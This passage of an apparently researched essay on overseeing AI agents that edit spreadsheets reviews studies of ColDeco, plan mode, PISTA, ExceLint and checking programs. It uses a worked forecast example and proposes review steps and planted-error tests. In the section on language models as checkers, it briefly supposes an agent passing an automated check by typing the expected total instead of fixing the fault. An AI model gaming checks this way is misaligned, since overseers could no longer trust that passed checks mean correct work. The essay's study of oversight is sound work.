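The helper columns did not significantly improve these results. On one of the faulty tasks, six of the 12 people with helper columns gave a wrong verdict, compared with three of the 12 without them, though this difference could be due to chance. The fault was in the last branch of a chain of conditions, and users had to split the calculation four times to reach it. One participant found it hard to tell which columns mattered as their number grew. Participants still rated the helper columns an average of 4.5 out of 5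 for inspecting values.

Ferdowsi and colleagues blame the time limit and the complexity of the faulty tasks, which is plausible. But the faulty columns were the more complex ones, so the experiment can't separate the difficulty of the task from a tendency to accept whatever the system produces. The experiment also had no group without ColDeco, because the researchers believed its features would be "trivially better" than no debugging tool. Galletta's experiment is a reason to doubt this, since access to the formulas made no measurable difference there.

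*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) says that helper columns and row summaries in spreadsheets improve people's ability to diagnose faults, but ColDeco's own results don't support that claim. The 2025 paper also suggests that people may evaluate AI-generated code more reliably from other representations than from natural language. That seems right for formula changes, because a sentence such as "updated the East region" could describe either a correct edit or the constant in F4.

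The ColDeco prototype explains new columns in a single table. It does not handle single values such as the forecast's total, and its researchers did not test it on edits to existing formulas.

### Approving a plan first

A user can also review an agent's plan before it starts work. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Microsoft of a prototype of Copilot's plan mode, which the company has since released in Excel. The agent asks questions about the task, then proposes a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. The user can edit the plan, run all of it, or run only the first few steps and look at the result.

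Each of 24 participants did one task with the plan mode and a similar one without it. Some made a budget and a personal schedule, and others chose a holiday and a film from large tables. Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. With the plan mode, they needed an average of 1.4 rounds of corrections afterwards, compared with 2.2 without it. When asked about creativity and collaboration, they preferred the plan mode on almost every question. But they took longer with it, and the finished workbooks had much the same content either way.

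Participants also liked having controls that most of them didn't use. Fourteen praised the ability to edit or rearrange the steps, but only two edited the plan directly, and six chose to run part of the plan and check the result before continuing. These were short tasks with little at stake, so people might be more careful with a company's accounts. Still, if stepwise review is optional, many users will probably skip it.

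Kumar and colleagues compared the workbooks' contents but not the correctness of their formulas, so the study doesn't show whether planning prevents faults. They also told the agent to keep the plan readable by omitting low-level details, so a plan for the forecast might include "Add West below Coast" but leave out the total's range. Sabouri and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which plausible but flawed plans easily misled users.

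### Reviewing each step with PISTA

PISTA pauses automatically when the agent changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps, such as whether to summarise data in a PivotTable or with formulas. Each step includes the smaller operations needed for the change. The researchers chose this step size because participants in the first study found very small steps tedious and very large ones hard to check.

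At each stop, a panel shows what the agent did and why, along with the formula and the cells it reads and fills. The user can ask a question or correct that step alone. If the correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old branch for comparison. Before the first step, PISTA also lists decisions the user may want to change, such as how to handle missing values.

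Sabouri and colleagues then compared PISTA with a baseline, the same agent without these features. The baseline edited the spreadsheet directly and wrote a summary of its work. Sixteen people aged 21 to 31 did one task with each version. Twelve were graduate students, and the others worked in financial analytics. Both tasks involved writing formulas and cleaning data, and each had five requirements.

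| Average result | PISTA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Coded points in the participant's explanation | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |

The first row shows almost no difference. Participants met an average of 2.65 out of five requirements with PISTA and 2.5 with the baseline. About half of the requirements remained unmet with either version, so checking every step did not lead to a correct workbook.

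Participants found slightly more issues with PISTA, but the paper gives no significance test for this difference. The researchers counted an issue whether the participant or the tool found it. They also don't report how many issues there were to find, so readers can't calculate what share participants missed.

The clearest benefit was that participants could explain the agent's work better. After each task, they described what the agent had done and why, and the researchers counted the points they made, such as a step, a reason, a formula or a specific cell. Participants made more points with PISTA, and a difference that large would be unlikely if the two versions were equally good (*p* = 0.015). This is evidence that they knew more about what had happened, although PISTA had also given them explanations they could repeat, and participants with the baseline talked mainly about errors.

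Correcting the agent was easier too. With the baseline, many participants were reluctant to ask for a correction because the agent might redo everything and break something that worked. With PISTA, they could correct one step in a short prompt. Twelve of the 16 said PISTA gave them a stronger sense of ownership of the result.

The display of formulas and ranges, the feature closest to a formula comparison, was among the least used. Only six participants (38%) used it, while 15 used the branches and ten used the explanations. The explanations often named the formulas, so some participants may have thought they didn't need the display. Sabouri and colleagues report that participants found checking manageable because they could see the formulas, but the low use of this display suggests that reviewers can't be relied on to open a separate panel to see them.

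### Whether oversight needs participation

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that oversight needs people to take part in the agent's decisions as it makes them, rather than better review after the fact. But their study doesn't test better review, because the baseline gave people a summary, not a list of changed formulas with the old and new versions side by side. The results show that PISTA has advantages over a poor form of review after the fact, but they don't show that it is better than a good one.

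PISTA also differed from the baseline in many ways, so the study can't show how much the pauses contributed. Five participants said that the list of decisions drew their attention to discrepancies they would have missed. PISTA presents that list before the work begins, so an agent could offer it without pausing at every step. The paper's claim that participants caught errors they would have missed in a review after the fact rests on their own impressions. A fairer test would plant the same faults in both conditions and give the baseline group a formula comparison.

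Involving people during the work is still useful. A user who corrects a wrong assumption early keeps the agent from building more steps on it. A comparison of two files also can't show which alternatives the agent considered. People may find it easier to compare one step with what they expected than to work out the agent's reasoning from a finished workbook.

If the agent had paused after adding West to the forecast, the user would also have seen a new region and an unchanged total before the higher costs could distract from the omission. A comparison program can show the same thing by replaying the edits, but a person who follows the steps sees it without having to ask for a replay.

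However, no step contains the fault in the total, because the agent never edited that formula. The user has to notice that an edit is missing, which people are bad at. PISTA should stop when the agent overwrites the sum in F4, because that changes a formula. But if the agent treated that edit as a small part of adding West, the user might see only an explanation of the new row. PISTA also uses the same language model to write the code, explain it and present the formulas, which comes close to letting the model check its own work. A comparison of the two files would list the change to F4 regardless of how the agent described it.

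Some reviewers can't take part, such as a manager or an auditor who receives the workbook weeks later. Sabouri and colleagues recognise this, and argue that their semantic diff would also help people who review the result afterwards. Their proposal is therefore a way to improve the kind of review that their conclusion dismisses.

### When a helpful display reduces checking

Participants trusted PISTA more than the baseline, and one said that they therefore "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking. This is only one remark, but it is worrying because PISTA's users did not end up with noticeably better spreadsheets. They trusted PISTA more because they could see its work, even though they had no evidence that the work was more accurate.

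*Spreadsheet debugging* (2022) reports a controlled experiment in which 59 people looked for faulty formulas with and without a debugging tool. The results indicate that such tools can lead people to rely on them too much, and that telling users about a tool's limits may help. A comparison display should therefore not present an empty list of warnings as proof that the workbook is correct.

People's preferences are a poor guide to which displays help them notice errors. Sabouri and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, who made people think before accepting an AI system's advice. This reduced their reliance on the system, but they preferred less demanding designs, even though they performed worse with them. People also rated ColDeco's helper columns highly, although the columns didn't help them find more faults. Designers should therefore test a display by planting faults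 and counting how many people find, as Galletta and colleagues did.

### A display for the forecast

The table below is a mock display of the agent's edits. It lists the results and their causes first, then changed formulas grouped by block, ranges that may not have expanded, and routine adjustments.

| Part | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Results and causes | Margin: 20.0% → 15.0%. Profit: 296 → 222. Cause: costs changed from 1,184 to 1,258. |
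| Results and causes | New region West: 30 in each quarter, 120 for the year. No effect on total, revenue, profit or margin. |
| Formulas by block | Yearly sums (F2:F7): five of the six cells add up their own row. Exception: F4 (East) changed from `=SUM(B4:E4)` to the constant 280. |
| Ranges to check | Total (F8): `=SUM(F2:F6)` leaves out the new cell F7 (West, 120), which has the same formula as the cells above it. If included: total 1,600, margin 21.4%. |
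| Routine adjustments (1, folded) | Revenue: `=Forecast!F7` → `=Forecast!F8`, because the total moved down one row. |

*Results and causes* come first because most users care about the results, but no study here tested this order. A busy user might stop reading after the first entry, because it fully explains the lower margin. The second entry is meant to prevent this, since a new region that affects nothing should look odd. A line above the table could also give the number of overwritten formulas and ranges to check.

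*Formulas by block* is the best-supported part. Calculation View's list made debugging faster, and participants in PISTA's first study wanted to see the logic behind a change instead of a highlight on every cell. But both studies tested something slightly different from a list of changes. The benefit of showing the old formula beside the new one and naming the exception in a block is inferred. Both features do the comparing for the reader, unlike the formulas in Galletta's experiment.

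*Ranges to check* is also an inference, because no study here measured whether such a warning helps people find a range that should have expanded but didn't. The entry names the missing cell and shows what would happen if the total included it, so the user can decide whether the omission is intentional. The display should also state what the check can't detect, such as a new row beyond a blank one. The experiment with 59 people gives some support for stating such limits.

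Folding the *routine adjustments* keeps the list short. Calculation View hides constants for the same reason, but its researchers did not test the effect of hiding them. The comparison program should fold a change only when the new formula exactly matches the translated old one, and always show how many changes it has folded. A user who suspects the program has matched the wrong rows can then expand the folded changes.

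The program should generate every entry by comparing the two files and recalculating, not from the agent's summary. The agent's explanation can appear beside an entry if the display labels it as the agent's. Clicking an entry should select its cells on the grid so that the user can see them in context.

The same display would also work in stepwise review, with a shorter version at each pause. After the agent added West, the display would have shown no changed results and one range to check. The user could then have corrected the total before the agent changed the costs.

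## Carrying out a review and deciding whether to accept the changes

A clear display of changes shortens a review, but the reviewer still has to know what the workbook should contain. Grossman and colleagues call the difficulty of trusting a spreadsheet supplied by someone else "the problem of confidence". Anyone can display a model's formulas to check that it uses them, but checking that its results are accurate is harder, because most models address a problem that nobody has modelled before and so have no known answers to test against. An edit is easier to review than a new workbook because the old version shows what everything outside the request should still look like.

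### The steps in order

1. *Keep an untouched copy.* The user should save it before the agent starts, in a folder that the agent can't edit. Every later comparison depends on this copy, and an undo command or change log may not be able to replace it.
2. *Write down what the request should change*, before looking at the result. For the forecast, that means a row for West with a yearly sum of 120, a total of 1,600, costs of 1,258, profit of 342 and a margin of 21.4%. Nothing else should change. A reviewer who sees 15.0% first can easily blame the higher costs, but one who expected 21.4% will look for a mistake.
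3. *Recalculate both versions* with the same program. Otherwise, out-of-date results can hide an effect of the edit or look like one.
4. *Check the structure, then the formulas and ranges.* Structure comes first because the list of changed formulas is unreliable if the program has matched the wrong rows. The forecast has one inserted row, a constant in place of the formula in F4, and a total whose range stops just above the new row.
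5. *Check the main outputs* against the list from step 2. The total is 1,480 instead of 1,600. This check needs no special software, but it misses F4, which shows the right number.
6. *Change some inputs* and see whether the results respond. This step finds both of the agent's faults, even if the reviewer missed them in the list of formulas.
7. *Decide on each change*, and on each change that should have happened but didn't.
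8. *Record the decisions*, with the request, both files, the reasons and the tests. The record should also list what nobody checked, so that the next reviewer doesn't assume the whole workbook is sound.

In a large workbook, step 5 may reveal a wrong result without showing where the error is. A workshop paper by Jannach, Schmitz and Shchekotykhin in *Software Engineering Methods in Spreadsheets* (2014, edited by Hermans, Paige and Sestoft) describes a way to narrow the search. Their program lists every formula that could explain the wrong result, then has the user enter the correct value of one intermediate cell at a time. It chooses the cell that should rule out the most explanations. In a preliminary test on a sales forecast with 143 formulas and one fault, the program needed 11 entries to find the right explanation among 89, compared with about 47 when it chose cells at random. A reviewer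 can apply the same idea by hand, starting with a subtotal halfway between the inputs and the wrong result.

### Decisions on the forecast

| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New row 7 with West's figures and yearly sum | Accept | The user asked for it, and the formula matches its neighbours |
| Costs changed from 1,184 to 1,258 | Accept | The user asked for it |
| Formula in F4 replaced with 280 | Reject and restore `=SUM(B4:E4)` | Nobody asked for it, and East's quarters no longer affect the total |
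| Revenue changed from `=Forecast!F7` to `=Forecast!F8` | Accept | Excel followed the total to its new row |
| Total still `=SUM(F2:F6)` | Change to `=SUM(F2:F7)` | The total should include West |

The reviewer can make both repairs by hand, since asking the agent to make them would produce a new set of edits to review. After the repairs, the total is 1,600 and the margin is 21.4%, as the reviewer expected. The reviewer should then compare the repaired workbook with the untouched copy and repeat the input tests, because a repair can also contain a mistake. This time, raising any of the 24 quarters by 10 should raise the total by 10.

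### Accepting some changes and rejecting others

Accepting the new row and rejecting the constant in F4 is a partial acceptance. It works here because restoring F4 doesn't affect the new row. When changes depend on each other, rejecting only one of them can break the workbook.

Suppose the agent had also put West's share of sales on the Summary sheet, with the formula `=Forecast!F7/Forecast!F8`. The reviewer wants to keep this figure but remove West from the forecast, and deletes row 7. The formula becomes `=Forecast!#REF!/Forecast!F7`, and the cell shows `#REF!`. The total still works because Excel shortens a range when one of its rows is deleted.

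A rejection can also leave a wrong number without any warning. Suppose the agent had correctly changed the total to `=SUM(F2:F7)`. The reviewer accepts West's row but rejects the change to the total because the request didn't mention that formula. The total goes back to `=SUM(F2:F6)` and shows 1,480, which is the same error the agent made in the original example.

Restoring an old formula can cause a similar error if its row has moved. If the agent had inserted West directly above East, East would now be in row 5. Pasting the old text `=SUM(B4:E4)` into F5 would show West's 120 for East instead of 280, and the total would be 160 too low. Copying the formula down from a correct neighbouring cell avoids this, because Excel adjusts the references.

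The reviewer should therefore group the changes before rejecting any. Two changes belong together if a formula in one refers to a cell that the other adds, moves or deletes. West's row and the longer range form one group, which the reviewer should accept or reject as a whole. The costs form a second group, and F4 forms a third.

Some changes depend on each other in ways that are clear only from the request. If the extra 74 in costs is the cost of serving West, a reviewer who rejects the West change should also reject the new costs. Otherwise the sheet will show a margin of 15.0% instead of 20.0%. A program can't detect this dependency because no formula connects the two changes, but the person who made the request probably knows about it.

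If the reviewer rejects only a few changes, it is easiest to undo them in the agent's version, starting with formulas that refer to other rejected changes. If the reviewer rejects most of the changes, it is safer to start from the untouched copy and redo the few good ones.

### When reviewing the changes is not enough

Comparing two versions does not reveal an error that the new version copies from the old one. Suppose the yearly sums in the original forecast had left out the fourth quarter, so that F2 was `=SUM(B2:D2)`. An agent that copied this formula for West would get 90 instead of 120. The new formula would match its neighbours, so the comparison would show nothing unusual. Changing West's fourth-quarter figure would not change the total, but the same would be true of the other rows in both versions. The reviewer would catch the error only by calculating West's 120 from the request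 instead of from the workbook.

An edit can also be correct when the underlying model is wrong. The forecast treats costs as fixed. If somebody doubles West's sales to 60 a quarter, revenue rises to 1,720, costs stay at 1,258, and the margin reaches 26.9%. Every formula does what its author intended, but the model includes no cost for the extra sales. A reviewer needs to know the business to object to that.

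Someone therefore has to inspect all of an important workbook at least once. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* reports that in one author's commercial work, an inspection takes a team of three to five people about 50 hours each, or 150 to 250 hours in total. The accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers in Amsterdam needed 25 to 75 hours for a workbook of moderate size. Few companies would pay for that after every edit, but a single full inspection gives them an old version they can trust, which makes every later review of changes more useful.

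### What automatic checks find

A program can check a whole workbook in seconds, including the parts that the agent didn't edit. *ExceLint* looks for formulas that break the pattern around them. It adds up the distances from each formula to the cells it uses. In the forecast, F2 uses the cells one to four columns to its left, so its distances add up to −10 columns and 0 rows. Every yearly sum has the same "fingerprint".

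ExceLint then divides the sheet into rectangles of cells with the same fingerprint and tests what would happen if an odd formula matched a neighbouring rectangle. It measures how irregular the layout is by its entropy,

−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *n*,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of cells in rectangle *i*, and *n* is the number of cells. A sheet with one large rectangle has an entropy of zero, and a sheet with many small ones has a high entropy. The program ranks each possible correction by

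*t* / (*e* × *d*),

where *t* is the size of the neighbouring rectangle, *e* is the fall in entropy, and *d* is how far the references would have to move. It favours corrections with a small *e* and *d* because a single wrong reference in a large block is more likely to be a mistake than a completely different calculation.

In a test on 70 workbooks, ExceLint had an average precision (the share of flagged cells that were wrong) of 64.1% and an average recall (the share of errors it found) of 62.1%. The median was 100% for both.

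These figures make ExceLint look better than it is. It flagged nothing in 33 workbooks, and the researchers counted its precision in each of those as 100%. In the other 37, the average precision works out at about 32%. Across all the workbooks, it produced 89 correct warnings and 223 false ones. The researchers' own audit had found 397 errors, so if both counts follow the same rules, ExceLint found about 22% of them. The researchers used ExceLint's coloured formula map in that audit, so they may have missed errors that the map doesn't make visible. They acknowledge that the true recall is probably lower than their figure.

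Still, ExceLint did much better than CUSTODES, a rival program that produced 52 correct warnings and 1,816 false ones. The coloured map may be more useful than the automatic warnings. Using it, the researchers found an error about every five minutes over 34 hours.

ExceLint would probably miss both faults in the forecast. It only suggests replacing one formula with another, so it ignores the constant in F4. It also makes no suggestion for a formula that only adds up a neighbouring block, because such totals always look different from the cells above them. It can find a wrong total by comparing adjacent totals, but the forecast has only one total.

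ExceLint can also flag the wrong cells. In Reinhart and Rogoff's workbook, it found the averages that left out five countries, but it marked the few correct formulas as the error because the faulty ones outnumbered them. It shows both groups, so a reviewer can see which is wrong. If an agent incorrectly changes most of a column, ExceLint could likewise flag the few cells the agent left unchanged.

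### Checking programs compared with people

In an experiment by Warren Anderson, 65 people and 11 checking programs looked for the same planted errors. The table shows some of the results.

| Planted error | Found by people | Flagged by programs |
|---|---|---|
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Incomplete range | 52% | 55% |
| Incorrect range | 57% | 9% |
| Missing variable | 58% | 18% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
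| All errors | 37% | 27% |

Automated checks and human review have different strengths, so it makes sense to use both. A program would probably have caught the numbers stored as text that cost a school £30,000, while a person checking the formulas might well have missed them.

Programs do much worse on accidental errors than on planted ones. For the 2010 study, Aurigemma and Panko used projected income statements that students had built. Other students ran Excel's Error Check and a program called Spreadsheet Professional on 44 of these workbooks, which contained 97 accidental errors. These students knew where the errors were and only had to decide whether each program had usefully flagged them, giving it the benefit of the doubt. Even so, Aurigemma and Panko concluded that the programs were "almost useless" for flagging these errors.

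The journal version, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2014), reports that both programs did very poorly on every category of error. People did about as well as in earlier experiments with planted errors. The study tested only two programs, on one kind of small model, and Excel has changed since. But its main lesson probably still holds: a workbook isn't necessarily correct just because a program finds no errors. The 2010 paper compares these programs to spell checkers, which catch "theb" but not "them" when the writer meant "then". The forecast's `=SUM(F2:F6)` is a mistake of the second kind, a valid formula but the wrong one.

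### Real errors found by comparing versions

Schmitz and Jannach used successive versions to find errors in Enron's workbooks. They looked for pairs of versions by reconstructing email conversations and by searching for similar file names. Their program then listed the formulas that differed, counting a change to copies of one formula only once. At least two experts judged whether each change corrected or introduced an error.

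One email said that a colleague had pointed out an error and that a result was "too low". Comparing the attached workbook with other versions showed that the sender had changed `=D4*1500` to `=D10*1500`. In another workbook, the author had forgotten to multiply a column by the gas price.

The researchers read a few dozen conversations and inspected about 200 files with the same names and at most three formula differences. They found 28 errors that made a number wrong and eight that made the workbook worse in other ways, such as wrong labels. Fourteen of the 28 were mechanical errors, nine were logic errors and five were omissions.

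These figures don't measure how often Enron's workbooks were wrong, because the search could find only errors that appeared or disappeared between two versions. A reviewer who looks only at an agent's edits will likewise miss errors that are in both versions. But the study shows that people can recognise a real error from a short list of changed formulas. In 19 of the 36 cases, the emails also mentioned the correction or its location, which is a good reason to keep the request and the reviewer's notes with the workbook.

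### Language models as checkers

A language model can read labels, so it might notice that a total of all regions should include West, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives little reason to rely on this yet. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, the top-scoring model fully repaired only 12% of the faulty workbooks, and in *MBABench*, four agents all made the same mistake. Neither study tested the most relevant task here, reviewing the changes between two versions of a workbook.

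*A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (Cheng, 2026) shows that a model's answer can depend on how it receives the workbook. The study gave GPT-4.1 50 tasks, such as writing and correcting formulas and checking data for consistency. With ordinary lists of cell contents, the model failed at least one of three attempts on 22 tasks. When it first received a summary with one entry per block of similar cells, including the R1C1 formula, it got all three attempts right on 16 of those 22.

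Cheng's company sells a product that uses this method, GPT-4.1 is an old model, and the paper doesn't report whether the summary caused new failures on the other 28 tasks. Still, if you use a model as a checker, it's worth giving it a list of changed blocks instead of the raw grid and asking it more than once.

In the same paper, Cheng proposes running static analysis on an AI system's output before the user sees it. Static analysis checks formulas by fixed rules, without relying on a model's judgement. The system could then show the user the result or send the work back to the AI to correct. Cheng and Rival had earlier developed an analysis that detects operations on the wrong type of data, such as comparing a number with text. For example, it could flag `="abc"+A15` if A15 may contain a number.

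Cheng describes the proposal in one paragraph and doesn't test it. A check of data types would miss both faults in the forecast, because they involve only numbers. The system would be more useful if it also had the old version, because it could then look for overwritten formulas and ranges that weren't extended, and run the input tests. The agent could correct both faults before anyone saw them. But an agent might also pass a check without fixing the fault, for example by typing 1,600 into the total, so the program would have to rerun every check after each correction.

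### When to use a second reviewer

A second reviewer is worth the time when a mistake would be expensive and one person is likely to miss it. This applies to changes to long formulas or to the logic of a calculation, and to requests where something could be missing. Panko's groups improved most over individuals at finding the errors that individuals found hardest. A changed constant, such as the forecast's costs, needs only a quick check against the request unless a large decision depends on it.

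A change with no visible effect may also need a second opinion, since neither fault in the forecast has a visible effect. Changes to defined names and macros may need one too, because they can affect many cells at once.

The two reviewers should work separately before they talk, so that the second doesn't simply agree with the first. Comparing their lists also gives a rough estimate of how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds six errors, the other finds five, and three are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors that the first one found, so the second list probably contains about half of all the errors. That makes about ten in total, of which the two have found eight. The real number is likely to be higher, because some errors are hard for anyone to spot.

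### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A company can test how well its reviewers find errors by planting known errors in a copy of a workbook and counting how many they catch. The number of real errors they find isn't enough to judge by, because the company doesn't know how many remain. Mills proposed planting errors in software engineering in 1972, to estimate how many were left in a program. If reviewers find six of ten planted errors and three real ones, they have probably found about 60% of the real errors. That would mean there were five, with two still undiscovered.

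This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, and they usually aren't. People tend to plant errors that are simple to define, and may not think of the kinds that occur naturally. Tests of checking programs show how misleading planted errors can be. In a study by Nixon and O'Hara, the two best programs passed the test on 80% and 84% of 17 planted errors, but the programs that Aurigemma and Panko tested on natural errors were almost useless. The studies used different programs, so the type of error may not explain the whole difference.

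Panko, writing in the workshop volume edited by Hermans and colleagues, advises researchers to use mistakes that people made while building spreadsheets instead of planted errors. A company could similarly save the errors it finds in its agent's work and use them in later tests. Schmitz and Jannach's collection is another source, though people made those errors, not agents. The test should include overwritten formulas that still show the right number and ranges that should have expanded but didn't, because a reviewer who looks only at results will miss them.

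Some of the test workbooks should contain no errors, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Panko also recommends recording how long each inspection takes and how serious the errors are. Seriousness matters because finding eight small errors does not make up for missing one that doubles the profit.

One small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. Someone who finds six of ten errors could have a true detection rate between about 26% and 88%. Panko wants at least 30 to 50 people in each group for an experiment, which few companies could manage. But they can repeat the test over several months and compare two ways of working, such as reviewing with and without a list of formula blocks. The reviewers shouldn't know which workbooks contain planted errors, since people who expect a test will probably check more carefully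 than usual. Someone also has to keep the test copies separate from the real files so that no planted error ends up in a workbook the company uses.
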